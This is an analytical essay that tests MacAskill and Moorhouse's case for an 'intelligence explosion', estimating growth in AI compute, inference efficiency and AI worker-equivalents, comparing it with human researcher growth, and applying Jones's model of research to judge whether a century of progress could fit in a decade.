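Developers also don't always try to get the lowest loss for their compute. Patel and Han say that leading models train on up to 100 times as much text for their size as the Chinchilla study recommends, because a smaller model costs less to run. If the errors from limited size and limited data both shrink with an exponent of 0.3, then a equals 0.15, and a model trained on 100 times the recommended text per parameter needs about 4.4 times as much compute to reach the same loss as one trained on the recommended amount. If a developer moved towards smaller models trained on more text,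 loss would understate the growth in its effective compute.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of release date. This would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods. OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures needed to make such a plot.

Loss can't be used to test the 3x from post-training, but Ivanov's data give a rough check. Among open-weight reasoning models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed pretraining loss. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the improvement (95% interval 35% to 75%) came from something that loss doesn't capture.

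In the central estimate of 45x a year, post-training accounts for only 29% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points, post-training would have to contribute a factor of about 4.3x, alongside 15x from pretraining, to match even the bottom of Ivanov's interval. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models. Developers of open-weight models can train them on the answers of stronger closed models, which raises the open-weight models' scores after pretraining without any comparable advance at the frontier.

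## From effective compute to a number of AI workers

Effective training compute determines how capable a model a developer can make. It doesn't determine how many copies of the model can work at once, which depends on the chips available to run it and on how much computation each copy needs:

AI worker-equivalents = inference compute ÷ compute needed per worker-equivalent

A worker-equivalent is the amount of running AI that does the cognitive work of one person, on tasks the AI can do. The forum post *Counting AGIs* uses the same division to estimate how many human-level AI systems there would be at first.

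Suppose a developer's chips deliver 10^20 FLOP per second for inference, and one worker-equivalent needs 10^14 FLOP per second. The developer can run a million worker-equivalents. A year later, it has three times the inference compute, and better models and software do the same work with a quarter of the computation, so it can run 12 million. The growth factor for the number of workers is the growth factor for inference compute multiplied by the growth factor for inference efficiency.

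### Where 25x a year comes from

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply 2.5x annual growth in inference compute by 10x annual growth in inference efficiency to get 25x a year.

Two rough calculations support the 2.5x. First, the combined speed of Nvidia's AI chips had grown about 2.3x a year since 2019, and inference compute grows at the same rate if developers keep the same split of chips between training and inference. Second, AI companies' revenue was growing two- to threefold a year, and a dollar bought about 1.35x as much computation each year. Multiplying the low end of revenue growth, 2x, by 1.35x gives 2.7x annual growth in inference compute.

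The estimate of 10x a year is based mainly on prices. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022. By early 2025, Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04. That is a 500-fold drop in a little over two years, which is closer to 15x a year, so 10x is an underestimate for this pair of models. But GPT-3.5 had 175 billion parameters and the Llama model has 8 billion, so the newer model needs about 22 times less computation per token, which explains only part of the price drop. The remaining factor of 23 must have come from cheaper chips, better serving software and lower profit margins.

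### How better training lowers running costs

MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a theoretical reason to expect 10x. They say doubling effective training compute very roughly halves the cost of running a model of a given ability, and effective training compute grows by about 10x a year. They cite experiments by Jones (2021) on a simple board game, which found that using ten times the compute in training had about the same effect as using 15 times the compute during play.

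For language models the link is probably weaker, as their footnote shows. If better methods halve both the parameters and the text needed for the same ability, in line with the Chinchilla study, training compute falls to a quarter, but the compute used per token only halves. A tenfold gain in training efficiency would therefore reduce the compute needed to run a model by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

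Developers can improve on this by using extra compute to train a smaller model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 2,000 per parameter. By the usual formula, that took more than twice as much compute as GPT-3, which is about twenty times larger. Developers can also distill a larger model into a smaller one. Both methods require a lot of physical compute for training.

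The main weakness of the 25x figure is that it depends on training runs continuing to grow. The 10x growth in effective training compute includes growth in physical compute, which MacAskill and Moorhouse put at 4.5x a year. If training runs stopped growing, only the 3x from better methods would remain. The table shows how fast the number of AI workers would then grow, with inference compute still rising 2.5x a year.

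| Growth in effective training compute | Running cost falls in proportion | Running cost falls with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 10x a year | 25x | 7.9x |
| 3x a year, with no growth in training runs | 7.5x | 4.3x |

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this in a conservative scenario with no growth in training compute. They assume that efficiency improves 2.5x a year and inference compute grows 2x a year, which multiply to 5x a year.

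In Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many*, doubling physical training compute along with inference compute quadruples output, because the developer has twice as many chips to run the model and the model needs half as much compute to do the same work. This holds only if this compute requirement falls in inverse proportion to training compute. If it fell in inverse proportion to the square root of training compute, output would rise about 2.8-fold.

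### Falling prices at a fixed level of ability

Newer data show that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13x a year. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report, Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI identified the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of maths, science and puzzle-solving. They used the cost of a whole answer because a model with cheap tokens may use many of them.

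The rate at which the cost falls varies a lot. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could reach a high score on a test of graduate-level science for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004. On average across the five tests, the cost falls by 66% a quarter when a score has just been reached for the first time, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Over a full year, those rates would make the same score 75x and 4.7x cheaper. An earlier summary by Epoch AI gives a range of 9x to 900x a year, depending on the level of performance.

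Some of this fall in price doesn't reflect a lower cost of production. The first developer to reach a new level of ability may charge a premium until competitors catch up. Emberson and Roodman suggest this as one explanation for the fast early fall, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, but they didn't test it. If they are right, 4.7x a year is closer to the true fall in cost, though the early fall may also be fast because the easiest efficiency gains come first. Margins also differ between developers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for GPT models, while Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 at close to cost. If the two models were equally efficient, a customer who switched from GPT to Kimi would pay about half as much, but the same chips would do no more work.

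Prices can also fail to reflect gains in efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing by roughly 10x a year, much faster than chips' capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size. A shortage could keep prices high even while the cost of producing each token fell.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also count improvements in computation per dollar twice, because they multiply the fall in dollars per token, which already reflects cheaper computation, by growth in the amount of computation. If a dollar buys 1.35x more computation each year, a 10x fall in price means only a 7.4x fall in the computation needed per token. That would lower their 25x figure to about 18x.

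### Chips that run agents better

Counting FLOP per second understates how much better chips have become at running AI agents. To write each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, along with a stored record of the text so far. In long tasks that record gets very large, and chips spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic.

Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x. The estimate covers all AI chips sold up to each of those quarters. According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the 90% interval is 4.2x to 5.1x, and the index assumes an agent with 262,000 tokens of stored text that takes in about 1,000 new tokens with each request. By mid-2026, Nvidia's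 Blackwell chips provided about half of the total computing power but 73% of the capacity for agents.

The index is theoretical, and when Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 (a recent Blackwell chip) produced about half the predicted output. Growth will probably slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6x growth of the whole stock. The GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200, but Epoch expects the next generation to have only about 2.2 times the GB300's capacity.

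Multiplying 4.6x by the 13x fall in price to get 60x a year would count better chips twice. On one agentic workload, Nvidia's B300 does 12 times as much work per dollar as the H100, according to SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX*. The comparison spans four years of hardware, so chips and more compact number formats together account for about 1.9x a year. Dividing 13x by 1.9x leaves about 7x a year for better models and software, between the 3.2x and 10x that the two links with training compute imply.

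If hardware capacity grew 4.6x a year, the number of AI workers would then grow by about 32x a year. If the price fell only 4.7x a year, the growth would be 12x. Epoch AI's longer-run estimate that hardware capacity grows 3.4x a year would lower these results to 24x and 9x. The 25x figure is still reasonable, but toward the upper end of this range. It also depends much more on hardware for agents than MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation suggests.

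A leading developer's AI workforce could grow faster than the world's. OpenAI used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Its power use roughly tripled each year, and newer chips also do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is rising 4x a year.

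### How many workers a developer could run

An estimate of the number of workers needs four inputs:

workers = (chips × tokens per second per chip × 86,400) ÷ (tokens per hour of human work × hours in a working day)

The 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day, because chips can run around the clock. As an example, a developer might have 500,000 recent Nvidia chips for inference and run a model like Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI estimates that with this model, the world's 3.4 million Blackwell chips could produce 6 billion tokens a second, or about 1,800 per chip, if each request had 25,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

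The tokens needed for an hour of human work are harder to pin down. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, according to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*. With 300,000 tokens an hour and an eight-hour day, the result is

(500,000 × 1,800 × 86,400) ÷ (300,000 × 8) ≈ 32 million

Other plausible inputs give very different answers.

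| Assumptions changed | AI worker-equivalents |
|---|---|
| None | 32 million |
| 128,000 tokens of input per request | 2.7 million |
| 8,000 tokens of input per request | 106 million |
| 1 million tokens per hour of human work | 9.7 million |
| 30,000 tokens per hour of human work | 324 million |
| Longest input and most tokens per hour | 0.8 million |
| Shortest input and fewest tokens per hour | 1.1 billion |

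The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of about 1,300. The lower results are probably more realistic for agents that work on long projects, because these agents need long inputs and many tokens. However, the figure for 128,000-token inputs is based on chips processing the whole input again for each request, while agents can usually reuse a stored version. A larger model would lower the count, because each token would take more computation.

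A mistake in the number of tokens per hour matters less for the growth rate. If the true figure is ten times higher in every year, every year's count is ten times too large and the growth factor is unchanged. The mistake would mainly affect when AI workers become as numerous as people. Even a thousandfold error would move that date by about two years at 25x growth a year, or about three years at 9x.

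### Published estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to 300 million. It estimated about 19 trillion tokens a day for GPT-5 in two ways. One used the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips and a guess at the model's size. The other multiplied about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day by an assumed average of 4,000 tokens and added an allowance for business use.

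To convert tokens into workers, Epoch first assumed that a person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would give 80 million workers. A second estimate, based on GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks, gave 2.4 million to 24 million. Epoch then combined the two approaches. The task-based estimate is a better guide, because nobody knows whether a token of human thought does as much as a token from a model.

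Comparing chips with the human brain gives a much lower number. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, the same hardware could match only about 100,000 brains. But estimates of how much computation the brain does are very uncertain, and a model may need far more or far less computation than a brain for the same task.

The other estimates use different definitions, so their totals can't be compared directly:

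- caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates that half an hour on an H100 does an hour of expert work, on tasks that models can already do. Nvidia's installed chips at the end of 2024 could therefore have supplied at most 8 million hours of work every hour. Since chips never stop, that equals 24 million people working eight hours a day.
- 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) puts the worldwide total in early 2026 at only 6.8 million. It assumes about 360,000 tokens per hour of work, leaves half of commercial capacity idle to handle peaks, and bases one of its three methods on what customers pay for AI.
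- Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, count the chips that manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027. These could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees with the best current models, or 8 billion with a cheaper one.

The 8 billion comes from about 1.9 billion agents running nonstop. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes 40, so each agent counts as 4.2 employees. This calculation treats an hour of an agent's time as equal to an hour of a person's, which may be too generous. At 30 tokens a second, an agent writes 108,000 tokens an hour, which is close to the minimum GPT-5 needed to do an hour of human work.

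The number of agents per chip is also uncertain. NVIDIA reports that, on an Artificial Analysis test that replays real coding sessions, each GB300 can run 57.5 agents with the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, while an H200 can run 1.4. That is a 41-fold difference, compared with the eightfold difference in Epoch's index. The gap may be larger on this test because such a large model leaves an older chip little memory for the agents' stored text. NVIDIA sells both chips and has an interest in a large gap, and a different model or required speed could also change the result a great deal.

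Having enough hardware to run hundreds of millions of agents doesn't guarantee enough demand for their work. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the compute served paying customers at current prices, annual revenue would be $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion. But on current trends, the leading developers would earn about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Prices would have to fall or demand would have to grow much faster for customers to use all that capacity.

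### More copies, faster copies or better copies

The 25x figure assumes that developers use all their gains to run more copies of a model at a fixed level of ability. They can instead use the same compute to run fewer copies at higher speed, or to run a more capable model.

Running each copy of a model faster can greatly reduce the number of copies that the same chips can run. When a group of chips generates the next token for many users together, it reads the model's parameters once for all of them. Serving more users at once yields more tokens per read, but each user waits longer. In Epoch AI's simplified formula for a rack of 72 chips running Kimi K2.6 with short inputs, total output rises until about 870 users share the rack. With 100 users, each copy would run about 1.4 times as fast as with 870, but the rack would produce a sixth as many tokens.

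Running fewer, faster copies is worthwhile when each step of a task depends on the one before. Two million slower copies and one million copies that are twice as fast have the same total output, but the faster ones can finish a long proof or debugging session in half the time. At 35 tokens a second, a copy writes at about four times the speed of human thought. But if it needs 300,000 tokens to do an hour of human work, it takes about 2.4 hours.

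A more capable model can be worth more than many extra copies of a weaker one. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the best researchers in some fields are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. They also cite a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people, who voted on moves suggested by four strong players. For some problems, no number of weaker copies can replace a better model. Customers mostly choose models near the frontier, which shows that developers don't use all their gains to make old levels of ability cheaper. Counting AI workers at a fixed level of ability therefore misses the value of the new abilities.

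MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect total AI research effort to grow faster than 25x a year, and say that the 3x a year from post-training would raise it to 75x. Multiplying the two probably counts some gains twice. The fall in the price of reaching a fixed score already includes improvements from post-training, because the cheaper models that reach that score have had post-training too. Some post-training methods also make models write longer answers, which raises the compute needed per worker.

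A count of copies can also overstate how much work gets done. If people have to check or redo part of an AI worker's output, adding more copies also adds to the work those people have to do.

Copies of one model also tend to have the same blind spots, and they can get in each other's way. Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* reports on a test by researchers connected with NTT Research and Harvard, in which each agent in a group saw part of a flag and the group had to agree on the country. Groups of 16 did best, because smaller groups had too little evidence and larger ones split into opposing camps. Organising the agents better might raise that limit, and many tasks don't need agreement.

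Growth in the number of AI workers doing research also depends on whether the share assigned to research changes. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume this share stays roughly constant, but at OpenAI it may be rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. At that pace, use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so it must soon slow to the rate at which OpenAI can add chips and make its models more efficient.

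## How AI growth compares with human population growth

The world's population is growing by about 0.8% a year and its research workforce by about 4.4%. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the amount of research AI systems can do is growing 25x a year. This gap is so wide that the exact human figures make little difference. The comparison depends much more on how much research AI does now and how long its growth lasts.

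### Population and researchers

The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then slowly decline. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak* (2026) said a new edition was due in July 2026, but the UN still presents the 2024 edition as its flagship report.

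Population growth peaked at over 2% a year in 1963, as Ortiz-Ospina notes in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (2026). Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses the UN's figures, puts growth at 0.83% for 2026 and 0.5% by 2046. Growth has slowed because fertility has fallen. Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. A population needs about 2.1 to stay the same size in the long run. The UN attributes 79% of the increase through 2054 to the large number of young people already alive.

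The human population may peak much earlier than the UN expects. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that world fertility is probably already below replacement. They put the peak at 2056, according to Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. The date hardly matters for a comparison with AI, because even the UN expects the population to grow by only 26% in total, from 8.2 to 10.3 billion. A quantity growing 25x a year grows by 26% in less than four weeks, and one growing 2x a year does so in four months.

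The number of researchers is growing faster than the population. It grew by an average of 4.4% a year from 2015 to 2023, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), which uses UNESCO data. UNESCO had earlier counted 13.7% more scientists in 2018 than in 2014, or growth of about 3.3% a year, as reported in Global Issues' *UNESCO report highlights need for greater investment, diversity in science* (2021).

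Our World in Data's *Number of R&D researchers per million people* counts researchers by working time, so two people who each spend half their time on research count as one. The figures cover the humanities as well as science and engineering, and include master's and doctoral students who do research. In 2023 there were 1,486 researchers per million people, or about 12 million worldwide.

### Why the number of researchers can't rise quickly

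The research workforce is growing mostly because a rising share of people go into research. Researchers per million people rose from 1,141 in 2015 to 1,486 in 2023, or 3.4% a year, while the population grew about 1% a year. The share can't rise forever, but it could still rise a lot. Europe and Northern America have 4,358 researchers per million people, and Sub-Saharan Africa has 88. If the whole world reached the density of Europe and Northern America, the number of researchers would rise 2.9-fold, which would take about 25 years at the current rate.

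It also takes about 25 years to raise and educate a researcher. Almost everyone who will be doing research in 2050 is already alive, so even a sudden rise in births would add very few researchers before then. Governments and companies can add researchers faster by hiring people from other skilled jobs, but those people come from the same limited pool of graduates.

That pool has been growing about as fast as research. Enrolment in higher education rose from about 100 million in 2000 to 269 million in 2024, or 4.2% a year, according to Ethical Marketing News' *Number of students in higher education more than doubled in 20 years*, which reprints a UNESCO release. Enrolment now equals 43% of the usual age group, so sending every young person to university would multiply it by only 2.3.

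Recruiting more human researchers could not keep pace for long with AI research effort growing 25x a year. If every person on Earth became a full-time researcher, human research effort would rise about 670-fold. AI research effort would grow by about the same factor in two years.

### The argument as premises and conclusion

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* measures AI research effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely and without advanced AI, needed to make the same contribution. AI reaches parity when it contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. The extra output from a human scientist using an AI tool therefore counts as AI's contribution.

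With those definitions, MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument runs as follows:

1. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.
2. AI research effort grows by at least 25x a year.
3. AI research effort will reach parity with human research effort.
4. When it does, it will still be growing much faster than human research effort, and will go on doing so for years.
5. Total research effort will therefore start to grow far faster than it does today.

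They then conclude that the world will probably see a century of technological progress in a decade, but this conclusion also depends on a premise about how research effort turns into technology.

UNESCO's data support the first premise well. The second is less certain, partly because it rests on the assumption that research effort rises in line with the number of AI workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this assumption reasonable but accept that others may disagree.

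The third premise is a forecast. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought parity was likely within two decades and possible well within one. Part of their evidence was that the length of machine-learning tasks models could generally complete was doubling about every seven months. On that trend, models would be able to do many month-long tasks in three to six years.

Month-long tasks may come sooner than that. Epoch AI's analysis of METR's tests found that task length was doubling two to three times as often for reasoning models as for other models. But those tests credit a model with a task even if it fails half the time. Researchers also have to choose which questions to pursue, coordinate with other teams and wait days for experiments, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out. Completing month-long tasks would be strong evidence that parity was close, but wouldn't amount to parity.

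### What "600 times faster" means

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI research effort is growing at least 600 times faster than human research effort. They divide the annual growth rate of AI research effort, 2,400% (25x), by that of human research effort, 4%.

The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends on the choice of a year as the period.

| Period | AI growth at 25x a year | Human growth at 4% a year | Ratio |
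|---|---|---|---|
| A month | 31% | 0.33% | 94 |
| A year | 2,400% | 4% | 600 |
| A decade | About 10^16 % | 48% | About 200 trillion |

Each row uses the same two growth rates, one for AI and one for the human population. The ratio rises because compounding over a longer period adds far more to the faster-growing quantity.

Continuous growth rates avoid this problem. They are the natural logarithms of the growth factors, and their ratio is the same for any period:

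ln 25/ln 1.04 = 3.22/0.039 ≈ 82

AI research effort doubles every 2.6 months and human research effort every 17.7 years, so AI effort doubles 82 times as often. If human research effort grows by UNESCO's figure of 4.4% a year instead of 4%, the ratio of annual growth rates falls to about 545, and AI effort doubles about 75 times as often.

The figure of 82 is the better measure of relative pace and the one to use to work out how long AI takes to catch up. The figure of 600 is how many times more research AI adds in a year than people do, and it holds only if the two start level. If each does 100 units of research a year, then a year later people do 104 and AI does 2,500, so AI has added 2,400 units and people have added 4. If AI had started at 0.1 units, it would have added only 2.4, less than people did.

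MacAskill and Moorhouse write that even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, total research effort would still grow far more rapidly than before. This holds only if the slowdown applies to the annual percentage growth rate rather than the continuous rate. A hundredth of 2,400% is 24% a year, six times the 4% growth rate of human researchers. But a hundredth of the continuous rate is only 3.3% a year, which is below 4%, so AI would never catch up.

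### How long AI would take to reach parity

A growth rate alone gives no idea of when AI will matter to research, because that also depends on where AI starts. If AI now supplies a fraction s of human research effort and grows by a factor g a year, while human effort grows 4%, the time to parity in years is

t = ln(1/s)/ln(g/1.04)

| AI effort as a share of human effort today | 25x a year | 5x a year | 2x a year |
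|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 0.7 years | 1.5 years | 3.5 years |
| A thousandth | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 10.6 years |
| A millionth | 4.3 years | 8.8 years | 21 years |

The starting level matters much more when growth is slow. A thousandfold error in it moves the date of parity by about two years if growth is 25x a year, but by more than a decade if growth is 2x a year.

Growth in total research effort would speed up very abruptly just before AI research effort matches human effort. If AI starts at a thousandth of human effort and grows 25x a year, total effort rises by 6% in the first year, barely more than without AI, then by 60% in the second and almost tenfold in the third. If AI effort grows 5x a year, the change is slower, with total effort rising by about 4%, 6%, 13%, 44% and 140% in the first five years. The lack of any visible effect on the pace of research is weak evidence against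 very fast growth in AI research effort, because there would be little to see even a year or two before AI matched human effort.

Nobody has measured AI's current share. Estimates of how many AI workers one developer could run differ by a factor of about a thousand, and they cover only tasks that models can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse use an illustrative starting point of 100,000 expert-level AI researchers, compared with about ten million human researchers. If their number grew 25x a year, the AI researchers would match the human ones in about 1.4 years and outnumber all 8 billion people in about 3.5 years.

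### MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenarios

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect growth of 25x a year to continue unchanged. They set out two scenarios for the decade after 2025, alongside current rates. They note that the numbers are averages and that much of the growth in any one factor could come in a short burst.

| Annual growth | Current | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5x | 2.5x | 2.5x |
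| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | 2x | 8x |
| Inference compute | 2.5x | 2.5x | 2.5x |
| AI research effort | At least 25x | At least 12x | At least 50x |
| Increase over the decade | Not given | At least 10^11-fold | At least 10^17-fold |
| Stated ratio to human growth | At least 600 | At least 300 | At least 1,000 |

In both scenarios, training runs grow 10,000-fold before power shortages and other limits stop that growth, and inference compute grows by the same amount. In the moderate scenario, methods improve in step with the growth of training runs. At current rates, efficiency improves about 5.4-fold for every tenfold increase in training compute, so four tenfold increases would improve it roughly 1,000-fold. In the rapid scenario, AI systems improve AI methods, which produce better AI systems that improve the methods further. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that this software feedback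 loop adds another factor of a million.

For the rapid scenario, the text gives a 10^16-fold rise, or about 40x a year, but the factors in the table multiply to 10^17.

A second pair of scenarios covers the decade after parity.

| Annual growth | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | None | 2x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5x | 5x |
| Inference compute | 2x | 2.5x |
| AI research effort | 5x | 25x |
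| Increase over the decade | About 10^7-fold | About 10^14-fold |
| Stated ratio to human growth | 100 | 600 |

In the conservative scenario, parity comes only after power shortages have stopped training runs from growing. There is no feedback loop, and the other two factors grow about 30% more slowly than now. In the aggressive scenario, parity comes soon, while training runs still have plenty of room to grow, and there is a feedback loop. The continuous growth rate is twice as high in the aggressive scenario, because 25 is 5 squared, although the stated ratios make it look six times as high.

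A later passage overstates the conservative case by a factor of a thousand. It gives a ten billion-fold (10^10) rise in AI research capability in the decade after parity if compute scaling halted, while the table gives 10^7. The table is correct on its assumptions, since growth of 5x a year for ten years comes to about 10^7. A ten billion-fold rise would need growth of 10x a year.

The conservative scenario is also less conservative than it looks. It assumes that efficiency improves 2.5x a year with no growth in training runs, while the moderate scenario assumes only 2x a year with training runs still growing. If efficiency gains came in proportion to training compute, as the moderate scenario supposes, the conservative scenario would have none. Methods might plausibly keep improving without a feedback loop, because at parity AI would be doing as much research as people. But 2.5x a year would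 then be an estimate of what AI researchers could achieve rather than a cautious lower limit.

### The slowest growth that still supports the conclusion

Total research effort will eventually grow faster than it does now as long as AI research effort keeps growing faster than about 4% a year. But MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that achieving a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to rise at least 600-fold over those ten years. They also consider whether it might need to rise 10,000-fold, to allow for the time and equipment that physical experiments need.

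The growth rate that this takes depends on how much research AI does when the decade begins.

| AI effort as a share of human effort at the start | Growth needed for 600-fold | Growth needed for 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.0x a year | 2.7x a year |
| A hundredth | 3.0x a year | 4.0x a year |
| A thousandth | 3.8x a year | 5.0x a year |

Starting from parity, the lowest sufficient growth rate is about 2x a year, or 2.7x with the allowance for experiments. Both rates are far below 25x.

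In all four of MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenarios, growth easily exceeds this threshold, but they assume that the cost of running a model falls in proportion to growth in effective training compute. If it falls only with the square root of that growth, as their reasoning about language models suggests, growth in the moderate scenario drops from 12x to 5.6x a year and in the aggressive one from 25x to 7.9x. In the conservative scenario, it drops from 5x to 3.2x, which is only slightly above the threshold.

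If efficiency stopped improving, growth in the conservative scenario would come only from inference compute, which doubles each year. That is almost exactly the minimum rate needed for a 600-fold rise and too slow for a 10,000-fold one. If the percentage growth rate of AI research effort were divided by 100, to 24% a year, total research effort would rise only about fivefold in the decade after parity.

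Fast growth also wouldn't have to last the whole decade. At 25x a year, total research effort would rise 600-fold in about 2.2 years after parity, and at 5x a year in about 4.4 years.

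## Whether more AI workers mean faster progress

In the model economists most often use to study research, technology advances faster when the number of researchers grows faster. If AI workers could fully stand in for human researchers, and the number of AI workers grew 5x a year, they would bring far more than a century of progress in a decade. But research also needs experiments, equipment and kinds of work that AI can't yet do. If nothing can make up for a shortage of those, progress might become only a few times faster, however many AI workers there are.

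### Why a larger population invents more

Any number of people can use an idea at the same time. If one farmer invents a better plough, every other farmer can copy the design. A larger population has more people who might come up with such ideas, and everyone can use the ones they find.

Michael Kremer built a theory of history on this in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, however many other people there are, so technology grows at a rate proportional to the population. He also assumed that for most of history better technology led to more people rather than richer ones. Together these give

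population growth rate = c × population

where c is a constant. A population twice as large should therefore grow twice as fast. Kremer found that this fits estimates of world population from a million years ago until the 20th century reasonably well.

He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the most populous region, which comprised Europe, Asia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were so few regions and they differed in many other ways.

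The pattern broke down in the 20th century, when richer people began having fewer children. AI could bring it back, because a developer can use revenue to buy chips and run more AI workers on them far faster than a country can raise and educate researchers.

### Jones's model of research

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model that has become a standard way to relate research to growth:

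dA/dt = θ · L^λ · A^φ

- A is the level of technology, usually measured by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. dA/dt is how much it rises per year.
- L is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ measures crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If λ is 0.75, they make only 1.68 times as many, partly because some of them duplicate each other's work.
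- φ measures how existing knowledge affects new research. It is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and negative if researchers find the easy ideas first and leave the hard ones.

Dividing both sides by A gives technology's growth rate, g = θ · L^λ / A^(1−φ). For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of this fraction must grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the top grows at λn and the bottom at (1−φ)g, so

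g = λn/(1−φ)

Long-run growth in technology depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. If a country doubled its researchers once, technology would advance faster for a while. But as long as φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more research than the last, so growth would fall back to its old rate. If the number of researchers stopped growing, progress would gradually slow towards zero.

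Bloom, Jones and colleagues found strong support for a φ below 1 in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). US research effort had risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, yet productivity was growing no faster. They found the same pattern in computer chips, where maintaining Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* treats the large number of researchers already added as a complication for the view that AI researchers will raise growth. Jones's model is consistent with both. In the model, research effort grew by about 4% a year, which was enough to keep technology advancing at a steady pace, and much faster growth in effort would raise that pace. But no country has tested this prediction. Growth of 5x a year is about 40 times the historical rate in continuous terms, so applying the model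 to AI means extrapolating far beyond the data behind it.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse take λ = 0.75 and 1−φ = 2.4 from Bloom and colleagues. These values imply severely diminishing returns. Each time technology doubles, research effort must rise about ninefold to keep technology growing at the same rate. If research effort grows 4% a year, technology grows about 1.25% a year. Much faster growth in research effort gives very different results.

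| Growth in research effort | Long-run growth in technology | Time to make a century of progress at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 1.25% a year | 100 years |
| 2x a year | 24% a year | 5.7 years |
| 5x a year | 65% a year | 2.5 years |
| 25x a year | 2.7x a year | 1.2 years |

Technological progress would take several years to reach these rates. Allowing for this delay, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if research effort grew 5x a year for a decade, technology would improve about 50-fold, which is more than 300 years of progress at today's pace. Solving their equation directly gives 33-fold, or about 280 years.

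MacAskill and Moorhouse's 600-fold threshold for a century of progress in a decade combines two effects. Because of crowding, making progress ten times as fast takes 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5, times as much effort. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, sustaining that pace requires effort to grow ten times as fast as it does now, at 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by 1.4^10, or about 29. The product of the two factors is about 620, which they round to 600.

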